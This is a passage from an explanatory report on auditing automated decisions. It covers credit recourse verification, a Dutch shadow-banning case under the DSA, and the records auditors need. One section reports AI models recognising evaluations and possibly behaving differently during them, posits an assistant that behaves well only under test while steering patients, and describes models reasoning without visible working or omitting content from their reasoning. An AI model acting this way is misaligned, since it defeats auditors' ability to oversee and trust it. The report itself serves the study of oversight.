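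The result depends heavily on correctly describing what people can do. For the logistic regression model on the FICO data, another method found an apparent way to approval for about 99% of refused applicants when it enforced only simple rules, such as that some features can only increase. With the remaining rules added, 22.2% of refused applicants had no way to approval. DiCE, a tool that suggests changes applicants could make, proposed impossible changes to 42.1% of those refused by the boosted trees. An auditor who relied on such suggestions would mistake many closed options for open ones.

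A "no" is strong evidence of removal, but a "yes" means only that some route exists, which might take ten years or require money the applicant doesn't have. Kothari and colleagues recommend using the method to flag harmful models but not to certify safe ones, because real people face limits that the rules leave out. The method also can't certify a "no" when features vary continuously or when an action has uncertain effects. Removing an option is also sometimes the aim, as with a spam filter, which would work badly if spammers could get past it by changing a few words.

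Checking applicants one at a time has a further weakness, because the next applicant may resemble nobody in the data. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) extends recourse verification to whole regions, such as all plausible job applicants, and finds that checking individual cases does not show whether everyone in a region has recourse.

Recourse verification has a practical advantage over the reachability audit because the auditor can do it by submitting applications and reading the decisions, without access to the model's internals. A lender still has to allow thousands of hypothetical applications and disclose which facts the model uses.

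### Removed posts and demoted posts

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act covers both removing social media posts and demoting them, which means showing them to fewer people. A platform that does either because a post is illegal or breaks the platform's rules must give the person who posted it a clear and specific statement of reasons. A Dutch case tested this duty and showed why demotion is harder to prove than removal.

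In autumn 2023, Danny Mekić, a legal academic, criticised the privacy effects of a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse material on X. Other users told him that they couldn't find his account, which had apparently disappeared from X's search suggestions. X answered his emails with a general description of its policy. Its lawyers did not confirm until January 2024 that his posts had triggered a restriction, which X had since reversed. In July, the Court of Amsterdam (2024) found that removing an account from search is a restriction covered by Article 17, and that X should have explained it without waiting for repeated requests, according to *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024).

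Leerssen, a legal scholar, notes that users can test for this kind of restriction by searching for the account. Demotion is harder to notice, especially if it works through recommendations, and a user who sues over it may struggle to prove it happened. Suppose someone's posts average 1,000 views, with a standard deviation of 500. To detect a 20% fall reliably, they would need about 98 posts from before the demotion and 98 from after it. At one post a day, the second set would take more than three months to collect, and they still couldn't rule out that their followers had lost interest. The platform could find out in seconds by looking up its own ranking rules.

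In a separate case, the court ordered X to give Mekić access to information about how it had processed his personal data, with a €4,000 penalty if it didn't comply. Universiteit Leiden (2025) reported that the two sides were facing each other again in March 2025. Few users would go to so much trouble, so Leerssen thinks regulators, auditors and researchers with access to platforms' data will have to check whether platforms comply in general.

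Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) objects that the law makes platforms explain their restrictions to trolls, who can use the explanations to avoid the next one. X made a similar argument about the burden of explaining, but the court found no basis for it in the law. Leerssen accepts that giving reasons can help spammers and cost a great deal, but considers these problems mostly theoretical while so many users still get no explanation from platforms.

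The duty has a larger gap for the people whom steering affects. The platform has to inform the person who wrote the post, but not the readers who would otherwise have seen it. Article 17 also does not require a statement when a post ranks low only because the system predicts that few people will like it, which is how most steering on social media works.

### Systems that recognise a test

Active testing works only if the system treats testers as it treats everyone else. Even fixed software can be written to treat them differently, as when Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and polluted less during them. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered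 that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring the effect on behavior. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), researchers looked inside the model for signs that it took the situation for a test and that this shaped a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 36% of Claude Opus 5.5's. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of which way the choices changed, or by how much. The 43% and the 96% come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't show how often awareness had no effect.

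In the worst case, the assistant behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which would make both forms of influence harder to detect. Suppose it recognises 96% of tests and otherwise cuts the share of people who wait from 20% to 5%. Testers would see an average share of 19.4%, and the auditor would need nearly 70,000 people in each group instead of about 70 to detect the steering. If the assistant instead blocked every request to wait that it didn't recognise as a test, the auditor would need about 74 attempts instead of one. The block would still be far easier to find than the steering. A routine booking request may also be harder to recognise as a test than a typical safety test, which often puts the model in an unusual situation.

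The reasoning that many models write before they answer is becoming less reliable as evidence for auditors looking for steering. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on AISI's findings, describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working. The hardest would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest solved by the best earlier model would take about six. Recent models were also better at omitting particular content from their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. AISI didn't measure how often models do this without instructions.

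Records of real conversations have an advantage here because they contain no test for the model to recognise. An auditor could use them to check whether the assistant mentions waiting as often to patients as to testers. A large gap would suggest that the tests aren't representative, though the comparison would be fair only if patients and testers asked similar questions.

### The records and access an auditor needs

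An outsider can find many removed options with only an account and some patience, but usually needs the operator's help to audit steering.

| What the auditor wants to know | What the operator would have to provide |
|---|---|
| What did people see? | The full conversation or screen, including order and defaults, and a dated list of the options that existed |
| Did people get what they asked for? | Every request, including failed and abandoned ones, matched to the result |
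| How far does the presentation shift choices? | A randomly chosen group of users who get an even presentation |
| What would the system have done in another case? | A working copy of each version |
| Why does the system favour an option? | Its instructions, training rewards and any commercial agreements |

The random group matters most, because without it the auditor can't separate steering from other changes. If fewer patients wait this year than last year, the assistant may have become more persuasive, or a new trial may have favoured surgery. To judge whether a measured shift was manipulative, someone also has to read what the assistant said. These conversations can contain intimate medical details, so the hospital would need to remove names or let auditors read the transcripts only in a secure setting, with patients' consent where possible.

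*Auditable Agents* (2026) sets out five conditions for a defensible verdict on an AI agent's action. The auditor must be able to recover the action and its context, check it against a stated policy, identify who or what was responsible, and rely on a record that nobody has altered. For steering, the policy check is the hardest condition to meet. A policy such as "the assistant must not pressure patients" is much more open to interpretation than "the assistant must book any listed treatment on request," which is easy to check.

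The terms of access also affect how useful an audit is. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers say they didn't change any conclusions during the company's check. They expect different terms in future. A reviewer who sees only the company's account can judge the reasoning in it but can't discover a form of steering that the account leaves out.

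Audits also go out of date. *The Verification Tax* estimates how long a result remains useful by dividing its precision by how fast the system changes. If updates shift patients' choices by one percentage point a month, an audit accurate to within two points remains useful for about two months. A list of bookable treatments can also change overnight, but the auditor can recheck it with a few requests, whereas remeasuring a small shift in choices takes thousands of patients.

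A hospital could make some steering easier to audit by setting a numerical limit in advance. For example, it could promise that the order of the treatments and any default will not move the share choosing surgery by more than two percentage points, compared with a random order and no default. Glaeser thought only hard paternalism could have a measurable limit like this. Testing for a shift of that size would take about 9,800 patients in each group, which is feasible for a large hospital network but not for a single clinic. The limit wouldn't cover what the assistant says in conversation, and extending it to every shift in patients' choices would also count shifts caused by good advice as violations.
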